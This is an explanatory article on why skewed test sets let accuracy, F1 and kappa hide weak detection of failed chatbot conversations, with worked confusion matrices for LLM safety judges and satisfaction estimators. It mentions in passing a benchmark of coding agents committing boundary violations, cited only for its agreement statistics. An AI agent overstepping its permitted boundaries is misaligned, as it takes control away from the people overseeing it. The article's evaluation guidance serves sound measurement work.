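# How skewed test sets hide poor detection of failed conversations in conversational AI

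## Detecting failed conversations and scoring the detector

Companies that run chatbots and voice assistants need to know which conversations failed, but nobody can read them all, so they use software to find the failures. Researchers test that software on conversations that people have already labelled as acceptable or failed. Most of these test sets contain few failures, so accuracy, the usual score, is a poor measure of whether the software finds them. In one published test set, annotators marked 40 of 851 dialogue turns as dissatisfying to the user. In *CAUSE*, Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, to find such turns. It scored 95.3% accuracy on that set but caught none of the 40.

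Labeling every turn satisfactory achieves that score without a model, because 811 of the 851 labels (95.3%) are then correct. A rule that gives every case the majority label is called a constant detector. On a skewed test set, it is the baseline any real detector has to beat.

Studies use different labels for conversations that go wrong, including "dissatisfied", "frustrated", "invalid" and "unsafe". Here, a failure case is any conversation, or single turn in one, that somebody has given such a label. A detector is anything that assigns these labels automatically, such as a list of swear words, a trained classifier, or a large language model (LLM) with instructions.

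### What a detector is for

Much of the research concerns task-oriented dialogue, in which the user wants to do something specific, such as book a hotel or an appointment. The most urgent use of a detector here is to bring in a person when the conversation goes badly. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) studied a booking and reception system that their own company runs. They note that frustrated users often end the conversation abruptly and are unlikely to return. Detecting frustration in time lets the system try to repair the dialogue or transfer the user to a human agent.

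Users do not reliably make that request themselves. In *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied Chinese e-commerce conversations in which the system had failed to understand what the user needed. About 17.1% of users switched to human customer service and 9.7% quit, but 64.3% continued and supplied more information, so a failing conversation usually looks like one that is still going.

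The timing of the flag also seems to matter. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. An algorithm monitored chats that an AI agent was handling and passed troubled ones to human workers. It escalated 954 of 11,069 chats (8.6%) because it detected frustration or doubt in the customer, and these escalations tended to come late in the chat. Customers rated the escalated chats 0.93 points lower, on a five-point scale, than comparable chats that a person had handled from the start. Where workers stepped in on their own judgement, usually earlier, the drop was 0.52 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to timing, though the workers chose which chats to take over and may have chosen ones that were easier to save. The 8.6% also covers only the chats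 that the algorithm flagged, so it leaves out any frustrated customers the algorithm missed.

In medicine, a failed conversation can have worse consequences than a bad rating. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied a voice agent that makes routine follow-up calls to eye patients. They argue that no service can review every such call by hand, and that a frustrated patient may hang up before mentioning something clinically important.

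Developers also run detectors on finished conversations to find out what is wrong with the product. In a preliminary study, Sun and colleagues asked 12 experts to read 20 customer-service dialogues each and explain their ratings. The experts said the system had not understood the user's needs in 36% of the conversations rated very dissatisfied, and had understood the problem but could not offer a proper solution in 43%. These faults need different fixes, and a team that cannot find its failed conversations will not learn which fault its system has.

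Finally, developers use detectors in place of human raters. Human evaluation comes closest to showing how a system performs in real use, but Sun and colleagues describe it as intrusive, slow and hard to scale. A developer comparing this week's version of an assistant with last week's will therefore often use a detector to count the failures in each.

### Satisfaction estimators and LLM judges

User satisfaction estimation is the task of predicting how satisfied a user is at a given turn from the text of the dialogue up to that turn. Sun and colleagues built the dataset behind much of this work. Their annotators rated turns from 1, where the system neither understands nor fulfils the request, to 5, where it does both completely and efficiently. A rating of 3 means that the system partly satisfied the request or explained how the user could get what they wanted. Abolghasemi and colleagues reduce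 the scale to two labels, dissatisfied (1 and 2) and satisfied (3 to 5). They argue that two labels make the ratings less subjective, and that people reviewing logs need to find bad dialogues more than they need to distinguish normal ones from excellent ones.

The annotators gave each rating before seeing the user's next message. A detector working under the same rule has to evaluate the system's reply without seeing whether the user then writes something like "that's not what I asked for". This is harder than detecting a failure from the complaint, but it gives the system a chance to change course before the user complains.

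It also matters who decides that a turn failed. In the dataset of Sun and colleagues, outsiders read the dialogue and judged. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used labels that ChatGPT users gave their own conversations. Of 824 user messages in 107 dialogues, 17.8% came straight after a response the user had marked as dissatisfying. Saito and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which outsiders' readings of emotion often did not match what users felt. Two test sets can therefore differ in what "failure" means as well as in how much of it they contain.

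An LLM judge is a language model that labels another system's outputs, for instance as correct or incorrect, safe or unsafe. It can work from instructions, without a training set of labelled dialogues, and it costs far less than human raters. The assistant's reported score is commonly the fraction of its responses that the judge accepts (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*). Some judges instead compare two responses and pick the better one. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) notes that this format inherently yields balanced labels, so skew is mainly a problem for judges that grade one response at a time.

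### Hits, misses and false alarms

Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, give the counts for a real judge that looked for safety violations. The judge labelled 1,000 items, of which 83 were violations. Each item is a prompt with a response, which can be treated as a very short conversation. A confusion matrix sorts the items by whether they were violations and whether the judge called them violations. Failure is the positive class because, as in a medical test, "positive" means the thing the test is looking for.

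| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed (83) | 63 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Acceptable (917) | 133 false positives | 784 true negatives |

Five measures follow from these four cells.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure share (π) | failures among all cases | 83 of 1,000, or 8.3% |
| Recall on failures (r) | failures that the detector flags | 63 of 83, or 75.9% |
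| False-alarm rate (f) | acceptable cases that the detector flags | 133 of 917, or 14.5% |
| Precision | flagged cases that really failed | 63 of 196, or 32.1% |
| Accuracy | all cases with the right label | 847 of 1,000, or 84.7% |

People confuse recall and precision because both have the same numerator, here the 63 failures that the judge caught. Recall divides that number by all the actual failures, and precision divides it by all the cases the judge flagged. Recall matters to a team that must not miss an unsafe response, and precision matters to a team whose staff have to read every flagged case. About two in three flags are false here, even though the judge wrongly flags only about one in seven acceptable cases, because there are eleven times as many acceptable cases as failures. OpenAI makes the same point in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) with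 the example of an illness that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Accuracy combines the 63 violations caught with the 784 items correctly passed, so it mostly reflects the 784. A detector that passed all 1,000 items would be right about 917 of them and score 91.7%, seven points above a judge that catches three quarters of the violations. Its score would be even higher if failures were rarer. Google's developer material gives the example of a class that appears 1% of the time, where a model that never predicts it scores 99% and is useless.

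Readers of the original studies should check which class counts as positive. Lee and colleagues count a correct response as positive, so their "sensitivity" is the share of good responses that the judge accepts, and their "specificity" is recall on failures.

### Skew in training data, test sets and live traffic

Failures can be rare in the detector's training data, its test data, or the conversations it processes after deployment. The failure rate can differ across the three, and "imbalanced data" in a paper can refer to any of them.

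Skewed training data gives a detector few examples of the failed conversations it has to find. Abolghasemi and colleagues suspect that this is why their fine-tuned models did poorly on dissatisfied users, and they expect more balanced training data to help. *Reward-Driven Interaction* (2025) describes a related problem in a large commercial dialogue system, where a satisfaction model trained on real industrial data could not recognise rare user utterances, such as those garbled by speech-recognition errors.

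Live traffic can be far more skewed than any dataset. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Failures are rarer still, because the assistant mishandles only some of these conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the problem as telling hundreds of millions of safe interactions apart from the much rarer ones that need caution.

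The people who build a test set partly choose its share of failures. Michael and colleagues built their first set from six calls, with 75 frustrated patient turns and 75 others, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then took 24 more calls from the same deployed voice agent and kept every turn that had a clear label. Of those 564 turns, 65 (11.5%) were frustrated. They warn that these rates reflect their sampling, not how often patients get frustrated in deployment.

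The published score comes from the test set, and the other two kinds of skew, in training data and in live traffic, affect the score through it. Skewed training data tends to produce detectors that favour the majority label, which lowers the score almost not at all when the test set is skewed too. Live traffic matters because a test set sampled from it inherits its skew, and because the score is supposed to predict how the detector will perform there. Rebalancing the test set does not ensure that it will. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a satellite-image classifier with a precision of 0.794 on a balanced test set and 0.192 in operation, where about one image in twenty was positive. Adding failures to a test set also changes which failures it contains as well as how many, and either change can affect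 a detector's score.

### Grading the assistant and grading its grader

Evaluating an assistant requires different data from evaluating the detector, or judge, that grades it. Collot and colleagues call the first kind of data a benchmark and the second a golden set. A benchmark is a set of prompts given to the assistant, whose responses the judge then labels. A golden set contains prompts and responses whose true labels are already known, and it is used to test the judge.

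Golden sets would ideally be balanced, but they seldom are. Collot and colleagues give three reasons: the builders do not know the labels while they are collecting the items, rare behaviours such as safety violations are expensive to find, and the set needs responses from several models to expose biases specific to each. Discarding acceptable cases to balance the set wastes paid-for labels, and duplicating the rare ones distorts the data in another way. Golden sets therefore usually stay skewed, which is why the constant detector can score 91.7%.

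Skew also affects the assistant's grade. The judge in the example flagged 196 of 1,000 items, so a developer who used the raw figure would report a violation rate of 19.6%, when the true rate was 8.3%. Most of the flagged responses were acceptable. At the same false-alarm rate, the judge would flag about 14.5% of responses from an assistant that never broke a rule. Lee and colleagues work through the case of a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. Its raw score overstates an assistant's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is higher, so an assistant that is right 95% of the time would score about 87%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes reporting such raw scores, without a correction or confidence interval, as common practice.

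A test set deliberately filled with hard cases lowers the assistant's score instead. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a mental-health test in which LLM graders passed 27.3% of responses from the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model and 92.6% from the October version. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The 27.3% therefore partly reflects how OpenAI chose the cases. The rise to 92.6% is easier to interpret because both versions were given the same test, but it still depends on the graders, and the addendum does not give their error rates.

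A skewed golden set is most misleading when paired with a judge that accepts everything. Lee and colleagues use such a judge as their extreme case, which reports a 100% success rate for any assistant. On the 1,000 items above, it would score 91.7% accuracy while missing every failure.

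## How each score changes with the share of failures

A detector's accuracy depends on three numbers: the failure share π, its recall on failures r, and its false-alarm rate f. The failures it labels correctly make up a fraction πr of all cases, and the acceptable cases it labels correctly make up (1 − π)(1 − f). Adding the two gives:

accuracy = πr + (1 − π)(1 − f)

### Accuracy is a straight line

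If r and f stay fixed, accuracy changes linearly with π, from 1 − f on a test set with no failures to r on a test set with only failures. Accuracy falls as π rises if the detector recognises acceptable conversations better than failed ones. The constant detector, which passes everything, has r = 0 and f = 0, so its accuracy is 1 − π.

Take a detector that catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 6.3% of acceptable cases.

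| Failure share | Constant detector | Detector with r = 0.60, f = 0.063 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 76.9% |

When 5% of conversations are failures, a detector that finds three in five of them is three points less accurate than a rule that never flags a failure. When 50% are failures, the detector is 27 points more accurate than the rule, even though its own accuracy has dropped by 15 points. The detector behaves the same way in both cases, so a drop in accuracy after someone adds failures to a test set does not by itself show that the new failures are harder to detect. The formula gives the drop to expect from the number of failures added, and only the rest of the drop needs another explanation.

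The two lines cross where πr + (1 − π)(1 − f) = 1 − π. Subtracting 1 − π from both sides leaves πr = (1 − π)f, and solving for π gives:

π = f / (f + r)

For this detector, the crossing point is 0.063/0.663, or about 9.5%. At that share, it catches as many failures as it raises false alarms. Any detector beats the constant detector on accuracy only if more than half of its flags are right. The safety judge in the previous section raised 70 more false alarms than it caught violations, so its accuracy was seven points below the constant detector's. The condition is harder to meet when failures are rare. With 1% failures, a detector that catches 60% of them must keep its false-alarm rate below about 0.6% to beat the constant detector.

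(Once failures are the majority, the constant detector flags everything and its accuracy is π. The example detector stays ahead of that rule until failures reach about 70%.)

Accuracy stays the same as the share of failures changes only when the classifier gets the same share of each class right (r = 1 − f). *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example. Its classifier gets 60% of each class right, so its accuracy is 60% both on a balanced set of 20 items and on a set with 5 positives and 15 negatives, but its precision falls from 0.60 to 0.33.

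### Precision moves the other way

Of all the cases in a set, the detector correctly flags a fraction πr and wrongly flags a fraction (1 − π)f. Precision is the correct part divided by the total:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The ratio of real failures to false alarms among the flags equals π/(1 − π) multiplied by r/f. The detector determines r/f and the data determines π/(1 − π), so when failures are already rare, making them ten times rarer leaves about ten times as many false alarms for each failure caught.

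The next table follows a much better detector, with r = 0.90 and f = 0.01.

| Failure share | Accuracy | Precision | False alarms per failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.5% | 98.9% | 0.01 |
| 20% | 97.2% | 95.7% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 98.1% | 90.9% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 98.6% | 82.6% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 8.3% | 11.1 |

As failures become rarer, the detector's accuracy rises slightly while its precision falls sharply. Someone who tested it only on a balanced set would expect nearly every flag to be right, but in a service where one conversation in a thousand fails, about eleven in twelve flags would be wrong.

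Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, apply the same two rates to a hypothetical system that interrupts fraudulent calls. Among 100,000 interactions, 100 of them attacks, it stops 90 attacks and interrupts 999 legitimate interactions. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises precision from 8.3% to 47.4%. They recommend reporting every precision with the failure share it assumes, and using a range because that share is rarely known exactly. They also warn that a false-alarm rate measured on acceptable cases chosen to be difficult may be higher than the rate on ordinary traffic.

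The satellite-image classifier in the previous section had a precision of 0.794 on a balanced set, so its r is about 3.9 times its f. With that ratio and the share of positives in operation, the formula gives a precision of about 0.17, close to the actual 0.192. The change in the share of positives is enough to explain the whole drop.

Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that the recall for each class can be used to estimate precision on a new set with a different class mix, but old precision scores do not give the new recall. The estimate assumes that the cases within each class are of the same kind as before, which is a large assumption if somebody deliberately wrote the failed conversations for the test set.

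### F1 and macro-F1

Many papers report a score that combines several counts, rather than accuracy or precision. The table below gives the common scores of this kind for the first detector (r = 0.60, f = 0.063) and for a detector that passes every conversation.

| Measure | 1% failures | 5% | 20% | 50% | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 1 − π |
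| Precision | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.90 | undefined (no flags) |
| F1 on failures | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.76 | (1 − π)/(2 − π) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |

The detector is the same in every column. As the share of failures rises from 5% to 50%, its accuracy falls by 15 points and its F1 rises by 29. Two teams that added the same failures to the same test set could honestly report opposite results if one used accuracy and the other used F1.

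F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). It changes with π because precision does. Collot and colleagues object mainly that it ignores true negatives. A detector that flags every case gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.67 on a balanced set. F1 also depends heavily on which class is treated as positive. On a set with 5% failures, a detector that labels every case "satisfied" has an F1 of 0 if failure is the positive class and 0.97 if "satisfied" is.

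Macro-F1 avoids that choice by averaging the F1 for failures and the F1 for acceptable cases. It still changes with the share of failures, first rising and then falling in the table. A constant detector scores just under 0.5 on a very skewed set and 0.33 on a balanced one, so a macro-F1 of 0.49 on skewed data is suspicious. Weighted F1, which weights each class by its size, does not protect against this, since the constant detector scores 0.93 with 5% failures.

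Papers also use "macro-F1" for two calculations. Opitz found that some average the F1 scores of the classes, while others average precision and recall across the classes and then combine the two averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5. In a sample of 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. Almost three quarters either gave no reason for choosing it or gave only a phrase like "as is standard".

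### Kappa under skew

Jacob Cohen designed kappa to measure how far two human judges agree, and researchers now also use it to compare a classifier with the true labels. It subtracts the agreement to be expected by chance:

kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

"Chance" is the agreement that would result if both sides assigned labels at random but kept their overall proportions of each label. For a constant detector, chance equals accuracy, so kappa is zero however skewed the set is, which is an advantage over accuracy. But kappa changes with the share of failures even when the detector stays the same. In the table, it drops from 0.57 to 0.14 as failures fall from 20% to 1%.

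Several recent studies of LLM judges report kappa values near or below zero despite high raw agreement. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for boundary violations by coding agents, compares an LLM judge with human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two types that hardly ever occurred. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning, reports a kappa of −0.11 with exact agreement of 78.6%. Both papers attribute the low values to the "kappa paradox", in which one label is so common that chance agreement is high and a few disagreements can pull kappa down to around zero or below.

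For yes-or-no labels this explanation is only half right. Written in terms of the failure share, kappa is:

kappa = 2π(1 − π)(r − f) / [π(1 − q) + (1 − π)q]

where q is the share of cases that the detector flags. Everything except r − f is positive. Rare failures can pull kappa towards zero, but they cannot make it negative. It is negative only if the judge flagged a smaller share of the failures than of the acceptable cases. Suppose a human marks one violation in 100 cases and the judge marks a different one. They agree on 98 cases and kappa is −0.01, which looks absurd until one notices that the judge missed the only violation there was. One violation is far too few to condemn a judge, but 98% agreement is no reason to trust it either.

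*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. It relies instead on raw agreement and two adjusted coefficients, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. With two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one. On a set with 5% failures, a detector that never flags a failure would score 95% on raw agreement, 0.90 on PABAK and 0.95 on AC1. All three scores hide the poor detection that kappa would expose. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa, which seems safer.

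*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to users with signs of psychosis, prefers kappa to F1 on the grounds that kappa handles imbalance robustly. That is a fair reason if the concern is a judge that repeats the majority label. The paper's three judges had kappas between 0.56 and 0.75 against the human consensus, but this reason would not justify comparing the 0.75 with a kappa from a test set that had a different share of failures.

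Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, find cases where the worse of two classifiers gets the higher kappa against the same true labels. They also cite several defenders, who consider kappa useful as long as the reader can see how often each side used each label. Collot and colleagues reject kappa, arguing that correcting for chance makes sense between two fallible annotators but not when the true labels are known.

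### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall on failures and recall on acceptable cases, (r + 1 − f)/2. Youden's J is r − f. Neither formula contains π. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so the two scores always rank detectors in the same order. Any constant detector scores 0.5 on balanced accuracy and 0 on J.

Opitz shows that balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy after reweighting the cases so that both classes count equally. In the table above, accuracy at a 50% share and balanced accuracy at every share are both 0.77. Evaluators therefore don't need to rebalance a test set to find out that a detector is weak. Reweighting existing cases does not change balanced accuracy, and dropping or duplicating cases changes it only by sampling noise.

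Adding new failure cases can change r itself, because they can be easier or harder to detect than the old ones. If balanced accuracy falls after somebody adds failures, the cause is the kind of failures added or chance variation in a small sample, not the number added. An estimated recall of 60% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points if it is based on 40 failures, and about 2.5 if it is based on 400. Balanced accuracy corrects for the skew of a small test set, but it does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having few failures.

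### Choosing between two judges

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing an LLM judge, both because it doesn't depend on the failure share and because it reflects how well the judge preserves differences between assistants. If an assistant breaks the rules in a fraction x of its responses, the judge flags a fraction xr + (1 − x)f, where r is the judge's recall and f is its false positive rate. The difference between two assistants' flagged rates is therefore the difference between their true violation rates multiplied by r − f, which is J. A judge with a J of 0.6 shrinks a ten-point difference to six points, and one with a J of 0 flags all assistants at the same rate.

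Their main example compares the judge from the previous section, here judge A, with a second one on the same 1,000 items.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Recall on failures | 75.9% | 56.6% | 0% |
| Precision | 32.1% | 40.5% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| F1 on failures | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0 |
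| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

By accuracy, F1 or macro-F1 a developer would choose judge B, and by balanced accuracy judge A.

Collot and colleagues then simulated 100,000 such choices. Each simulation had three judges with random recall and false-alarm rates, and five assistants with true violation rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was whichever put the most pairs of assistants in the right order. They scored the judges on a separate labelled set and recorded how often the highest-scoring judge was also the best.

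| Score used to choose | Best judge chosen | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The gap widens as failures get rarer. When violations made up between 0.5% and 5% of the labelled set, the loss from choosing by accuracy was more than double the loss on a roughly balanced set, and accuracy became the worst of the four scores. More labels helped every score, but going beyond one or two thousand added little.

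The order of the four scores is probably more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. The simulation drew both rates uniformly between zero and one, so half of its judges were worse than random guessing, and developers seldom choose among judges like that. It also assumed that a judge makes errors at the same rate for every assistant. Collot and colleagues list this as a limitation, since LLM judges can favour responses from their own model family.

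The argument from J also doesn't account for sampling noise. For a given difference between assistants, the difference in flagged rates is 25% larger with judge A than with judge B. But judge A also flags more responses (19.6% against 11.6%), and a rate closer to 50% varies more from sample to sample. At this failure share, that variation is about 24% larger for judge A, which cancels nearly all of its advantage. For assistants that break the rules in about 1% of responses, judge B would be slightly better at telling them apart. J is a good guide to which judge will rank assistants better when the judges differ a lot, but it isn't decisive when they are this close.

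### When somebody has to read every flag

Balanced accuracy is also a poor guide for a team that acts on individual flags. Consider again the detector with r = 0.90 and f = 0.01. Cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.001 raises its balanced accuracy only from 0.945 to 0.950. If one conversation in a thousand fails, the same change raises precision from 8.3% to 47.4%, and the team reads about one false alarm for each real failure flagged instead of eleven.

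*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a competition for software that finds early cancer in the oesophagus. It argues that where disease is rare, even balanced accuracy can overstate how useful the software is to clinicians.

The choice between judges A and B depends on how many flagged responses the safety team can read. Judge B flags 116 responses, of which 47 are violations. Judge A flags 196. If the team can read only 116 responses and picks them at random from judge A's flags, it will find about 37 violations, fewer than with judge B, even though judge A has higher balanced accuracy. If the team has time for all 196, judge A finds 16 more violations than judge B but also raises 64 more false alarms. Judge A is then the better choice if catching one more violation is worth reading four more acceptable responses.

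Any single score implies how bad a missed violation is compared with a false alarm. Accuracy treats them as equally bad. Balanced accuracy treats a missed violation as (1 − π)/π times as bad, where π is the share of violations in the test set. That is 11 times in this set and 99 times in a set with 1% violations. These ratios depend on how many violations the set contains, not on how much harm a violation does.

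In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) therefore call it inconsistent with decision theory to choose a threshold by maximising Youden's J. They would start from the consequences of the decision instead. For suspected ovarian cancer, a common rule is to perform extensive surgery if the probability of malignancy is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians they consulted gave thresholds from 5%, which accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one, to 40%, which accepts up to 1.5.

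Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting net benefit, which is the number of failures caught minus the number of false alarms divided by the agreed rate. If one caught violation is worth nine false alarms, judge A's 133 false alarms cancel about 15 of its 63 catches, leaving a net benefit of 48, compared with 39 for judge B. At a rate of two, judge A's net benefit is below zero, which is worse than having no judge, while judge B's is 12.5. The two judges have equal net benefit at a rate of four.

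In live traffic with 1% violations, the break-even rate rises to about 36 false alarms for each extra violation caught. That may be acceptable when the violation is a mishandled conversation with a suicidal user, but it is surely too many when the user is a mildly annoyed shopper. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that balanced accuracy does not replace inspecting the confusion matrix, and that some safety teams will rightly put recall first.

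### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

Many detectors produce a score instead of a label, and the developer sets the threshold that the score must reach for the detector to flag a case. Moving this threshold changes both r and f. A ROC curve plots r against f for every threshold, and a precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Researchers often summarise either curve by the area under it. An LLM judge that returns only "acceptable" or "not acceptable" has a single point on each plot, so computing these areas requires a score as well.

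The area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable case. It does not change with the failure share, π, and a detector that gives every case the same score gets 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC) does change with the failure share, and the same detector gets π.

Saito and Rehmsmeier saw that movement as an advantage. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At the threshold where one classifier found half the positives, it raised 160 false alarms in the balanced setting and 1,600 in the skewed one, so its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. The ROC curves were identical in the two settings and did not show this drop. Saito and Rehmsmeier also constructed two classifiers with the same ROC AUC of 0.8, only one of which concentrated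 true positives among its highest scores. That one had the higher PR AUC, and a user who checks only the top of the list would strongly prefer it.

In real data, the program with the best ROC AUC may not have the best PR AUC. Saito and Rehmsmeier compared five programs for finding a type of gene, using a set with 111 such genes and 13,444 other candidates. The program with the best ROC AUC, 0.886, had a PR AUC of 0.054. Another had the best PR AUC, 0.106, and a ROC AUC of 0.772. An uninformative program would have had a PR AUC of 0.008.

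Researchers still make this case for precision-recall curves. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for imbalanced classification, cites it in support of PR AUC, and *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) notes that ROC AUC puts no limit on the share of flags that are false. Since 2024, however, at least three groups have argued that researchers took the case too far.

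Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply to Saito and Rehmsmeier in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They simulated three classifiers of different skill on sets of 10,000 cases with 1%, 10% and 50% positives. Each classifier's ROC AUC stayed the same across the sets, so skew does not inflate it. PR AUC changed drastically. Subtracting or dividing by the score of an uninformative classifier did not remove the effect, because its size depends on the classifier being tested. They argue that users who care about the top-ranked cases can measure the area under only the part of the ROC curve where the false-alarm rate is below 10%. This partial area distinguished classifiers that the full area could not, and it also did not depend on the share of positives.

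The precision-recall-gain curve, a more elaborate correction, rescales both axes by the share of positives. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox that includes the curve, warns that the area under it is often ill-defined for small samples with strong imbalance. Those are the samples people would most like to use it on.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, compared how ROC AUC and PR AUC change when a ranking improves. Suppose a detector ranks an acceptable case just above a failure, and a developer fixes the mistake by swapping them. ROC AUC rises by the same amount wherever in the ranking this happens, while PR AUC rises more if it happens near the top. The choice between them should therefore depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the failures are. McDermott and colleagues recommend PR AUC where false alarms are a serious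 problem and only the highest-ranked cases receive attention, and ROC AUC where missing a positive is the greater danger. They also prove that, under certain conditions, PR AUC rises more from improvements for the group in which positives are most common. A developer who tunes a detector by PR AUC could therefore neglect a group of customers whose complaints are much rarer than another group's.

Researchers searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that PR AUC is better for imbalanced data and found it in 424. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only works that do not make the claim.

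Van Calster and colleagues also see no grounds for calling ROC AUC misleading, but they add that no value of it shows that a model is useful. Much of the 2015 argument therefore still holds. Both sides accept the same arithmetic, and a team that reads flagged conversations needs to know precision, which ROC AUC does not show. The critics have shown only that PR AUC does not measure the detector alone.

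On a rebalanced test set, a precision-recall curve also loses its main advantage, because it shows precision at a failure share that the live system will probably never have. Saito and Rehmsmeier wanted the final test data to have the same class proportions as the original population. Where that is impossible, the ROC curve is enough to estimate the live system's precision. Each point on the curve gives an r and an f, which can be put into the precision formula with the live system's failure share.

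## How many failures the dialogue datasets contain

Many tests of satisfaction estimators use parts of the same dataset, User Satisfaction Simulation (USS). Sun and colleagues built it by hiring 40 annotators to rate 6,800 conversations from five existing collections. One of these, JDDC, contains real customer-service chats from Chinese e-commerce. MultiWOZ and SGD (Schema-Guided Dialogue) contain English conversations about bookings and information requests. In ReDial, people recommend films to each other, and in CCPE, an assistant asks users about their taste in films.

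| | JDDC | SGD | MultiWOZ | ReDial | CCPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 1 (very dissatisfied) | 120 | 5 | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| Rated 2 (dissatisfied) | 4,820 | 769 | 725 | 720 | 1,472 |
| Rated 3 (normal) | 45,005 | 11,515 | 11,141 | 9,623 | 5,315 |
| Rated 4 (satisfied) | 4,151 | 1,494 | 669 | 1,490 | 59 |
| Rated 5 (very satisfied) | 421 | 50 | 6 | 34 | 4 |
| Share rated 1 or 2 | 9.1% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 6.2% | 21.6% |
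| Accuracy of a constant detector | 90.9% | 94.4% | 94.1% | 93.8% | 78.4% |

(The ReDial ratings add up to 11,887, slightly more than the total of 11,806 that Sun and colleagues give. The shares here use the sum.)

If ratings of 1 and 2 count as failures, USS has 8,673 failures among its 99,650 ratings, and more than half of those failures are in JDDC. MultiWOZ and SGD together have about 1,500, most of which go into training. Abolghasemi and colleagues had only 40 failures among the 851 turns of their MultiWOZ test set, and 76 among the 924 turns of their SGD test set. A detector that never predicts a failure would be 91.8% accurate on that SGD test set.

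### Why so few turns get a rating below 3

In each collection, between 77% and 89% of the ratings are 3s. The wording of the scale explains much of this skew. Annotators were to give a 2 only if the system understood the request but failed to satisfy it "in any way", and a 1 only if it also failed to understand the request. Any partial help counts as "normal", which is a 3. A system that finds the right restaurant but cannot book a table would get a 3. A system that is halfway through a booking and asks which day the user wants would most likely get a 3 too, since it has neither failed nor finished.

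The annotators also rated each reply without seeing how the user responded to it. They could easily give a 3 to a reply that looked reasonable but missed what the user meant, even if the user objected in the next line.

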